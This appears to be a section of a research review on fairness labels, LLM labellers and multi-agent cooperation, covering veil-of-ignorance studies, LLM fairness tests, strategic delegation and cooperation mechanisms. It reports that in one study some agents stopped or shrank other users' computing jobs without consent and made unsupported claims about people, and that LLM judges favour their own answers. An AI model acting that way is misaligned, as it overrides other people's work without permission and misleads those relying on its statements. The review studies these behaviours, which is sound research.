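In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party that cares only about its own payoff, and is equally likely to become agent 1 or agent 2, averages 3 from (3, 3) and 2.5 from (5, 0). It prefers mutual cooperation, as a labeller who sums payoffs would. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rises to 7, the second average becomes 3.5 and both labellers prefer (7, 0). A party that dislikes risk might instead value each payoff at its square root. Then (3, 3) scores 1.73 and (7, 0) averages 1.32, so it still prefers mutual cooperation. An extreme dislike of risk leads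 to the minimum rule. Selfish labellers behind a veil can therefore produce welfare labels, but their attitude to risk determines which welfare rule the labels follow.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although most participants believed they were people. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or that of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while the rest chose behind a "veil of ignorance" and learned their field afterwards. The odds ratios below show how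 much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off.

| Study | People | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

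If 40% of people who know their position choose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 implies that about 63% of people behind the veil would. The much larger figure in study 1 has a very wide margin of error, so studies 2 and 3 are a better guide.

Self-interest alone would have had the opposite effect. Selfish people who knew their positions would have split about evenly, because those with sparse fields gained from one principle and those with dense fields from the other. Behind the veil, collecting as many trees as possible gave the higher average, so selfish people who didn't mind risk would all have chosen it. Attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil in study 1, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has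 just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call the choice fair.

The researchers then gave everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their own choice and would now lose by repeating it. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of the veil group repeated the choice, compared with 30% of people who had known their position. Among those who had chosen to maximise the total, the figures were 29% and 33%. Studies 1 and 3 also found that people were more likely to repeat choices made behind the veil, but studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference.

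Part of this gap reflects who made each choice. Someone who knew they had a sparse field could choose to help the worst-off for selfish reasons, and would then drop that principle if they moved to a dense field. So the veil seems to produce labels that people will stand by later, but possibly without changing anyone's principles.

Study 5 is the closest to preference labelling, because participants saw only bar charts of each player's harvest, much as a labeller might see only two lists of payoffs. The study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a developer who relies on a veil should probably describe in words who benefits from each outcome.

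### From stakeholder to arbitrator and back

Halko and Miettinen (2017), in *From ideals to deals*, put the problem of the 12 euros to people in a Finnish laboratory. Each group had a richer stakeholder with 6 euros, a poorer one with nothing, and two arbitrators. All four proposed a division, and the stakeholders also negotiated. A computerised dice roll then selected one of the proposals or the negotiated result to take effect. An arbitrator's proposal never affected the arbitrator's own pay. Participants alternated between stakeholder and arbitrator over three rounds.

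| Who proposed the division | Euros for the poorer stakeholder, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer stakeholder | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Arbitrators | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Richer stakeholder | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The stakeholders' proposals favoured themselves, but having been a stakeholder did not bias the arbitrators. In round 2, arbitrators who had just been the poorer stakeholder gave the poorer stakeholder 6.75 euros, and those who had been the richer one gave 7.11. If arbitrators had favoured their old positions, the first group would have given more than the second.

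Halko and Miettinen expected people who had been arbitrators to make more impartial proposals as stakeholders. Instead, the gap between the two stakeholders' proposals grew from 2.3 euros to 3.0, almost entirely because the poorer stakeholders proposed more for themselves. Halko and Miettinen suggest that arbitrating had drawn attention to the case for equal totals, which suited the poorer side. The evidence for the change is weak, since it was significant in one of their tests but not in another. In the negotiations, richer stakeholders who had been arbitrators demanded less than those who had not (4.7 euros compared with 5.4). But the experiment gives no reason to expect that practice as a neutral labeller will make a party neutral.

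The arbitrators also disagreed with each other. Their two most common choices were 6 and 9 euros, which correspond to the two readings of fairness. If every arbitrator had picked either 6 or 9, an average of 6.94 would mean that 31% picked 9. A reward model trained on those arbitrators' labels would learn a mild preference for (12, 6) over (9, 9), even though each arbitrator had a clear view.

### Fairness ratings that follow the money

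In *A matter of principle or a matter of money?*, Chugunova and Luhan (2026) kept people in the same position and changed only what they knew. Their 334 participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, and a third party then redistributed the tokens within pairs or left them as they were. Participants first rated the result from −3 (very unfair) to 3 (very fair) knowing how many tokens each person had but not what the tokens were worth. They rated the same result again after learning the values. Neither rating affected their pay.

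High earners raised their ratings and low earners lowered theirs. Among people who gave the same first rating, each additional euro of earnings was associated with a second rating about 0.11 points higher. The 140 people who received exactly the division they had earlier called fair showed no reliable shift of this kind.

A luck token was worth twice as much as an effort token, so learning the values could also have changed how equal a division looked. This is less likely to explain the whole effect because the analysis accounted for the partner's payoff.

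Chugunova and Luhan also describe an earlier experiment in which the same people judged redistribution both as observers and as parties. As observers, they generally thought it fair to redistribute income from luck and to let people keep income they had worked for. As parties, high earners thought it fairest to redistribute nothing, and low earners to share everything equally. A developer who needs the parties' own judgement of fairness should therefore, if possible, collect their labels before they know what the payoffs are worth to them.

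### What spectators lack

Spectators avoid these biases, but they usually have nothing to lose by answering carelessly. In Micheli and Gagnon (2020), *Unequal chances*, 82 students received a flat 5 euros to rate the fairness of hypothetical lotteries, so the study relied on their willingness to answer carefully. Halko and Miettinen's arbitrators had nothing to gain either, but their proposals could determine what two real people received. A developer could similarly carry out a few of the outcomes that spectators prefer.

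Spectators also know less than the parties do. A seller knows the lowest price it would accept, which a spectator has to guess or ask for. This makes no difference when the labeller can see the payoffs. But when the outcomes are two draft contracts, a spectator's ignorance of what each clause is worth to the parties could distort the ranking more than a party's bias would.

Spectators may care about how an outcome came about, which even a complete list of payoffs can leave out. In each of Micheli and Gagnon's lotteries, one person had a 90% chance of winning 10 euros and the other had a 10% chance. The students rated these chances as fairer when they depended on effort, knowledge, helping someone in need or the roll of a die than when they depended on gender, ethnicity or family income. A rule based only on payoffs can't distinguish these cases. If labellers know how an outcome came about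 but the reward model's input omits it, their consistent judgements will look like noise.

### GPT-3 and the matrix games

In an early test of language models in this role, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to label the outcomes of four two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt listed a game's four outcomes and named one of four objectives: the greatest total payoff, equal payoffs, the highest payoff for the worst-off player, or Pareto optimality, which means that nobody could get more without someone else getting less. GPT-3 gave each outcome a reward of 1 or 0 instead of comparing outcomes, and Kwon and colleagues used these rewards to train an agent.

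The correct answers for their version of Chicken show how much the objectives differ.

| Outcome | Greatest total | Equal payoffs | Best for the worst-off | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3, 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0, 0 | No | Yes | No | No |

The outcome (0, 0) fully satisfies the equality objective, even though it is the worst outcome for both players.

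On average, 61% of GPT-3's answers contained no wrong outcomes, compared with 19% when the prompt named no objective, a rate close to guessing. Agents trained on the labels always reached a correct outcome when the objective was the total or equality, and did so 75% of the time for the other two objectives. The agents did better than the labels because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome, while a GPT-3 answer scored zero if it included any wrong one.

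Kwon and colleagues also scrambled the games by attaching the same payoffs to different moves. This doesn't change which payoffs meet an objective, so a labeller that reads the payoffs should do equally well. But naming the objective raised GPT-3's accuracy by 48 percentage points in the standard games and only 36 in the scrambled ones. They suspect that the model had seen the standard games during training.

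GPT-3's definition of the worst-off objective was also partly wrong, and closer to the payoff a player can guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this mistake would reverse the label, because a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting but only 0 by cooperating, whereas mutual cooperation is best for the worst-off player.

In a negotiation over hats, books and balls, three examples with short explanations were enough to make GPT-3 label from opposite standpoints. An agent trained on labels for a "competitive" style finished about 3 points ahead of its partner on average, and one trained on labels for a "push-over" style finished about 3 points behind.

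Current models are far more capable than earlier ones and can probably pick the largest of four sums. It is less clear which rule they apply when asked only for a fair outcome.

### Equal divisions and envy-free divisions

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four language models from 2024 on ten problems that people had answered in an earlier study. The task in each problem is to find the fairest way to divide a few items, and sometimes money, among people who value the items differently. In one problem, three people share four items. The table shows how much each person values their own share in four of the possible divisions.

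| Payoffs | Total | Lowest | People who proposed it | Models that proposed it most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 45 | 32.6% | None |
| 48, 60, 52 | 160 | 48 | 28.1% | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 48, 40, 52 | 140 | 40 | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 48, 20, 97 | 165 | 20 | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B |

The division worth (48, 60, 52) is envy-free, which means nobody would rather have someone else's items. The equal division is not, because the first person values their own share at 45 and the second person's at 52. The envy-free division also gives all three people more than the equal one. Nearly a third of people proposed the equal division anyway, whereas GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

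Hosseini and Khanna describe this as a lack of alignment with human preferences, but in this problem the most common proposal from both GPT-4o and Claude was better for everyone than the equal division. In another problem, (47, 48, 43) has a higher total than the equal division, (45, 45, 45), but a lower minimum. People were equally likely to propose either one, at 26.2% each, while Claude proposed (47, 48, 43) in 77% of its attempts.

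Across all ten problems, people chose the most equal division available 30.7% of the time, and the models did so 6.5% to 8.5% of the time. People proposed envy-free divisions 43.8% of the time, and only Claude did so more often, at 51.1%. The models favoured envy-free divisions over equal ones, but they differed from people mostly in proposing equal ones less often.

Envy-freeness compares shares only on each person's own scale, so preference labels based on it would avoid the scale problem that affects sums of learned rewards. But the labeller has to see who received which items, because the payoffs (48, 60, 52) alone aren't enough to tell whether anyone would rather have another person's share.

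A labeller chooses between outcomes instead of proposing one, and having the models choose reversed the result for two of them. When Hosseini and Khanna offered the four divisions in the table as a menu, GPT-4o and Claude picked the equal one more than 80% of the time, although another gave everyone more. Labels like these would train agents to make all three people worse off for the sake of equality. A developer therefore can't use the solutions a model proposes to predict how it will label.

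Small changes to the prompt also changed which allocations the models chose. When asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or simply for an allocation, all four models usually maximised the total. In the problem where Claude had proposed (47, 48, 43) in 77% of attempts, listing the people in a different order cut that figure to about 4%.

### When the language model is a party

Hosseini and Khanna also told each model that it was one of the recipients. People in the earlier study had answered much the same as recipients and as outsiders, perhaps because they had nothing real to gain from a questionnaire. The models' answers changed, but not always in their own favour. In the problem in the table, GPT-4o most often gave the second person 60 when it was an outsider, but 20 when it was that person. In the problem with the real trade-off, it gave the third person 43 as an outsider and 52 when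 it was that person.

*Fair Like Us?* tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on questions that 150 people had answered as recipients. In these questions, four pirates share ten items, and the labeller judges its own share. In one example, the share is worth $73 out of $236, more than an exact quarter, $59.

When asked whether their share was acceptable, with everyone's items visible, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 30%. When asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, people kept their share 31% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 26%. The wording affected people's answers much more than this model's, though other models did respond to it. In their written reasoning, three of these models usually judged acceptability against a quarter of the total or against the other pirates' shares. When deciding whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own payoff,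 unless the division was already envy-free.

When a swap that helped both sides was available, the models accepted it more than 80% of the time, and people did so less than half the time. But a substantial share of people accepted a swap that helped another pirate and left them worse off, which most models never did.

An agent that insists on these strict standards may reject deals its owner would have accepted, because an exactly fair division often doesn't exist when items can't be split. *Fair Like Us?* leaves tests of models as impartial observers to future work. Until someone runs those tests on the same problems, it will be hard to tell how much of the strictness comes from the model being a recipient.

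A language model may also favour one side even when it has no payoff. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about images tend to give their own answers higher scores, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites several studies of the same tendency in text. If the labeller is a copy of one of the agents, it might prefer the trajectories in which that agent does well. This is a guess, because the studies concern the quality of answers, not the division of payoffs. The labeller might recognise its own work if it reads whole transcripts, but it can't if it sees only payoffs. Using a labeller from a different family of models would reduce the risk.

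A model's rankings are also an unreliable guide to how it will act as a party. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 personas with different priorities. They estimated how much each one valued its own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment, first from 15 standard preference tests and then from choices in three social dilemmas. They allowed for short-sighted planning and random errors, which can make a generous player look selfish. The test estimates did not consistently predict choices in the dilemmas, although a model fitted to one dilemma helped to predict choices in the others. Labelling is more like the preference tests than the dilemmas, so a model that ranks outcomes generously may not act that way as a party.

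### Checking whether a label reflects a preference

A labeller may also have no stable preference to report, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the 2026 study of annotators mentioned earlier. They searched two datasets for very similar items that the same person had scored out of 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum score for harm and a reworded version 0.

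Ghafouri and colleagues separate people who have no opinion but answer anyway from people who form one on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. They examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same item. They judged that 25 showed no opinion and 14 showed an opinion formed on the spot. Most of the rest looked like mistakes, such as not reading carefully.

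The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Collecting more labels would average out random errors but not a difference in one direction, so careless answers can shift the training goal. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators also reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That is weaker evidence, because removing any large group would reverse some close votes. Nobody has shown that this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

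Joint outcomes with stated payoffs give labellers more information than a greeting does. But the question of which outcome is fairer is value-laden, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect answers to such questions to be unstable.

The simplest check is to ask the same question again later, but even a labeller with a stable preference can fail it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who sums payoffs picks (3, 3) over (5, 0) 73% of the time, so two of their answers agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). That is hard to tell apart from the 50% agreement expected from someone who answers at random. For (3, 3) against (1, 1), the sums differ by 4 and the stable labeller's answers agree 96% of the time. Repeated questions are therefore much more useful for pairs that are not close.

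Repetition also can't detect labellers who understand the instruction differently. Someone who always splits new money equally and someone who always equalises totals will each answer consistently. Including the choice between (12, 6) and (9, 9) would distinguish them.

To measure the effect of a labeller's role, a developer could show the labeller the same pair of outcomes with the same instruction, once as agent 1, once as agent 2 and once with no stake. If the instruction asks for the higher total payoff or the fairer outcome, the answer shouldn't depend on the role.

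## When each party chooses the labels for its own agent

When two companies each train an agent, each company also chooses whose payoffs its agent's labels reflect. These choices form a game that the companies play before the agents meet. Suppose the agents will play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each company receives what its agent earns. Each company can use labels that follow either the sum of both agents' payoffs or its own agent's payoff. An agent trained on the sum always cooperates, and an agent trained on its own payoff always defects.

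| | Company 2 uses the sum | Company 2 uses own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 uses the sum | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company 1 uses own payoff | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the original dilemma again, so both companies choose own-payoff labels and end up with 1 each.

Requiring both companies to use the same labels solves the problem if someone enforces the rule. Both would prefer labels based on the sum of their payoffs, which give them 3 each, to own-payoff labels, which give them 1 each. But each could then gain 2 by secretly switching to own-payoff labels, so enforcement requires a penalty of more than 2 and a way to catch offenders. An inspector could look at the labels or pair the agent with a known cooperator and see what it does. In games where the companies disagree about what a fair bargain is, they would also have to agree on the rule.

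### Labels that reward cooperation only with cooperators

A company can protect itself without a common rule by using labels based on the minimum payoff, which train an agent to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Suppose each company chooses between these labels and own-payoff labels, and each agent knows how the other was trained. If two agents trained on the minimum payoff cooperate, their companies get 3 each, while every other combination of labels gives each company 1. A company then loses nothing by choosing minimum-payoff labels, and gains 2 if the other company does too. But two such agents might both defect, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium between them.

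In 2007, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues described a stricter condition in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. Their example is a divorce structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. A spouse can also act alone. The table shows what one spouse gets, using the payoffs above.

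| This spouse | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other cooperates alone | Other defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hires a tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperates alone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects alone | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than the others, and is a better one when the other spouse hires one too. Two self-interested spouses therefore have good reason to cooperate. But a flexible lawyer takes advantage of a spouse who cooperates alone, which an agent trained on the minimum wouldn't do.

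Training an agent like the flexible lawyer requires giving the labeller and the reward model information about how the partner chooses its actions. The payoffs (3, 3) and (5, 0) aren't enough, because the right label depends on whether the partner cooperates with everyone or only with agents like itself.

Conditions can also be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises. Similarly, if one agent copies its partner's move and the partner does the opposite of the agent's move, no pair of moves is consistent. Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than its final action, and by allowing only commitments that always produce a definite answer.

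With a rich enough set of such commitments, they prove that two players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each at least what it could guarantee itself. Commitments therefore make cooperation possible but don't determine how the players share the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the players could both cooperate and get 3 each, or they could toss a coin between (3, 3) and (5, 0), which averages 4 for one and 1.5 for the other.

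In a repeated game, an agent can instead judge its partner by the partner's behaviour. In the earlier Trust-and-Split results, for example, a company facing an Advantage Alignment agent would earn the most by using Advantage Alignment too.

### Owners who give managers other goals

So far, each company has had to choose between helping the other side and helping itself. But a company can sometimes earn more by training its agent to pursue something other than the company's own payoff. Economists have studied this since the 1980s as strategic delegation, with shareholders in place of companies and managers in place of agents.

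John Vickers made the argument in 1985 in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, which Daughety (1989) reprinted. In his example, firm A is deciding whether to enter a market that only firm B serves. B earns 10 if A stays out, 4 if A enters and B tolerates it, and 1 if A enters and B starts a price war. A profits from entering only if B tolerates it. A manager who maximises B's profit would tolerate A, so A enters and B earns 4. If B's owner instead hires a manager who is known to prefer a price war, A stays out and B earns 10. The owner gains by labelling the price war, which is worth 1 to B, as better than tolerating entry, which is worth 4.

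*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models competing firms in which each owner decides how much of the manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales. The managers then compete, knowing each other's contracts. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner wants an aggressive manager, because the rival's manager will respond by producing less.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same incentive among users of learning software. Each user reports their costs to an agent, and the agents then play repeatedly, each adjusting its behaviour to do well for its user. In a scaled-up version of one of their examples, the market price is $1 minus one cent for every 72 units that two firms produce together, and each unit costs 50 cents to make. The table shows each firm's true profit when its user reports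 either the real cost or 40 cents.

| | Firm 2 reports 50 cents | Firm 2 reports 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reports 50 cents | $200, $200 | $128, $224 |
| Firm 1 reports 40 cents | $224, $128 | $144, $144 |

An agent whose firm understates its costs to it produces too much, but the other agent learns to produce less, and the firm that lied earns more than it would have by telling the truth. If both firms lie, both earn less than if neither had. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Their equilibrium matches the one in Fershtman and Judd's model, where each owner bases 80% of the manager's incentive on profit and 20% on sales, which makes the manager treat a cost of 50 cents as 40.

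The result reverses if firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. Suppose each firm sells 43 units, minus twice its own price, plus the rival's price, and each unit costs $10. If managers maximise profit, both charge $21 and each firm earns $242. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, the owners make their managers act as if a unit cost $11.50. Both then charge $22, and each firm earns $252. Each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival's manager will raise prices too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also concluded that delegation makes competition over quantities fiercer and competition over prices softer.

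The owners gain at their customers' expense. Labels based on the sum have the same problem, because they count the payoffs of all the agents in the game but nobody else's. If the two firms in the table trained their agents on the sum of both profits, the agents would cut total output from 2,400 units to 1,800, which would raise the price from 67 to 75 cents, and each firm would earn $225. Fershtman and Judd excluded contracts that reward a manager for a competitor's profit, partly because such contracts could be illegal as a means of collusion.

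### When choosing other goals pays

Strategic delegation depends on the other side responding. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent trained on its own payoff defects no matter what its partner does, so a company gains nothing by committing its agent to cooperate. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user can gain by misreporting even when one action is always best for the user's agent, as long as the user would do better by committing to an action and letting the other side respond. In one of their games, the users' misreports leave both better off than honesty would.

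The other side also has to find out about the choice. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when everyone knows the contracts, delegation can turn any outcome that is efficient for the players into the only equilibrium. Hidden contracts are much weaker. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) finds that they can't work as commitments if everyone knows that the owner and manager have the same preferences about income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems of managing an employee. The rival then expects the owner to have chosen that contract. Katz also finds that they can matter when these conditions fail.

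Preference labels are usually private, and a company can retrain its agent after showing the labels to a rival, so it would also need to prove which version it is using. Learning agents partly avoid this problem because they respond to what the other agent does. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents, for example, never see each other's instructions.

Fershtman and Judd show that as more firms compete on quantity, owners go back to rewarding profit alone, because each manager has little effect on what the others do.

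A company might also choose labels that differ from its own payoff, for example by exaggerating them, to correct the mistakes of an imperfect agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) proves that, if the other agents' behaviour is fixed, the most a person can gain by misdescribing their goals is the difference between their payoff when the agent is told the truth and the highest payoff they could have steered it to, so honesty is optimal exactly when that difference is zero. In the production example, agents given honest labels respond optimally to each other's output, so the difference is zero and all of the gain from lying comes from the rival's reaction.

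### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Most people who use an agent will never train it on labels, but they still choose a standpoint when they tell it whose interests to serve. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists whether handing decisions to AI makes people more or less cooperative as an open question.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent serves one user with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all of them. They used five models, though not all of them in every setting: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max. The 77 scenarios fell into four settings:

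- In 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- In three scenarios, four programmers want their fixes merged before a release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- In 24 scenarios, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in.
- In 25 scenarios, a group shares a food order or a booking, and one member makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

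The table gives results for the two Claude models in the first three settings. The teams in the table could exchange messages.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
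| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. Without messages, teams almost never honoured it, and in the computing setting they achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

The clinic results depended heavily on whether a patient's details came in one call or several. When the details were spread over several calls, teams trailed coordinators by 8 points with Qwen3.8-max and by 36 with GPT-5.6-sol. When they all came in one call, the gap was between 0.3 and 12 points. Messages didn't reliably help in the clinic either. Teams without a messaging channel could still read shared patient notes, and for four of the five models they did at least as well as teams that could send messages.

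Much of the problem was that agents did too little, so these gaps don't measure selfishness. In computing teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol's took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment. An agent that pushed harder for its own patient would have done better on this measure, as long as someone rebooked the patient it displaced.

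In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because some agent was at least reallocating the budget.

Other failures were more like missed messages. In the group orders, the special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of the completed runs, but that agent had it in view in only 47% to 67%. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when they had it in view and 19% to 36% when they didn't. In most runs at least one agent also made a change that went against the request, and in more than half of the Claude teams' runs an agent made an unsupported claim about someone. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that either behaviour caused the gap.

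The remedies that worked differed by setting:

- **Computing budget:** Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When its instructions included ranking jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.
- **Software release:** Teams reached 97% of the best possible value when everyone knew the release manager's priorities and a lead dropped the lowest-priority fix at the start. Opus 5 did about as well without the lead.
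- **Clinic:** Three instructions raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above their coordinators. Agents had to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call.
- **Group orders and bookings:** Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73.1% of them for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% for a plain rerun. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

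Separate agents can therefore match a coordinator while serving separate users. But the remedies in the computing and release settings also gave the agents a common ranking of whose work mattered most, which is close to giving them a shared standpoint. The experiment varied the team's structure, instructions and tools, but not the labels the models were trained on, so it can't show how agents trained on own-payoff labels would compare with those trained on welfare labels.

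### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Separate agents can also make a group better off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the colours differently, so many trades could benefit both sides, but each player's values were private. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player without asking for approval. Players could choose on each turn whether to use the help.

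| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Change in the group's gains, in percentage points of the maximum | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Average joint gain from an accepted AI-assisted offer | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Average joint gain from an accepted manual offer | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

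The remaining 21% of players preferred no help. The baseline for the group's gains is an earlier experiment in which groups without AI achieved 54% of the maximum. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.033), and its p-value rose to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The evidence that delegates help groups is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the paper's abstract implies.

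Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people changing or ignoring good suggestions, often in favour of cautious, even swaps. Time pressure probably contributed, since the model took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn and left players less time to consider its advice, while a delegate acted without consulting them.

Manual offers were also better in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that spread to people who weren't using the AI, but players chose which turns to delegate. If they kept the turns on which they could see a good trade, their manual offers would look better even without that benefit.

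If the benefit is real, it creates a milder version of the label-choice problem. A player deciding whether to delegate has no reason to consider the other two players' gains, so too few players may delegate. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that looks for good trades for its user also helps its trading partners, since nobody has to accept a losing trade.

### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

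The parties can also change the game, rather than an agent's labels, so that a self-interested agent does best by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six language models from 2024 and 2025, each told to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common pool. Without any such change to the game, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

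The mechanisms were as follows:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see a new partner's recent history. In a fuller version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their move to a mediator, whose published plan depends on who else has done so.
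- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Mediation works much like the flexible lawyers. A contract can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma even for agents trained on own-payoff labels, as long as the labels are based on payoffs after any payment the contract requires. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 3, then (5, 0) becomes (2, 3). An agent then gets 3 by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Defecting is worse in both cases, since it yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

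In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to whichever models scored better. This simulation is the label-choice game, except that users choose among six ready-made agents instead of two kinds of label.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
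|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition between users makes outcomes worse when there is no mechanism, because the more cooperative models lose out and disappear. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it leads to almost full cooperation. But the simulation let users choose only among the six models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company trained an agent specifically to beat the mechanism.

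The models had to write the contracts and mediation plans themselves and then vote on them. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the three-player game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, but in a game about trusting a partner to share a return, most models wrote such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time.

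The gains from contracts were also unequal. With all six models equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114% on the same scale and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to Claude sometimes being too nice. A user who saw those scores would have a reason to switch to a tougher agent, even though the contracts had raised the total.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. In the repeated versions, this requires further rounds to be likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. If a company expects its rival to reject every contract and defect, it loses nothing by training its own agent to do the same.
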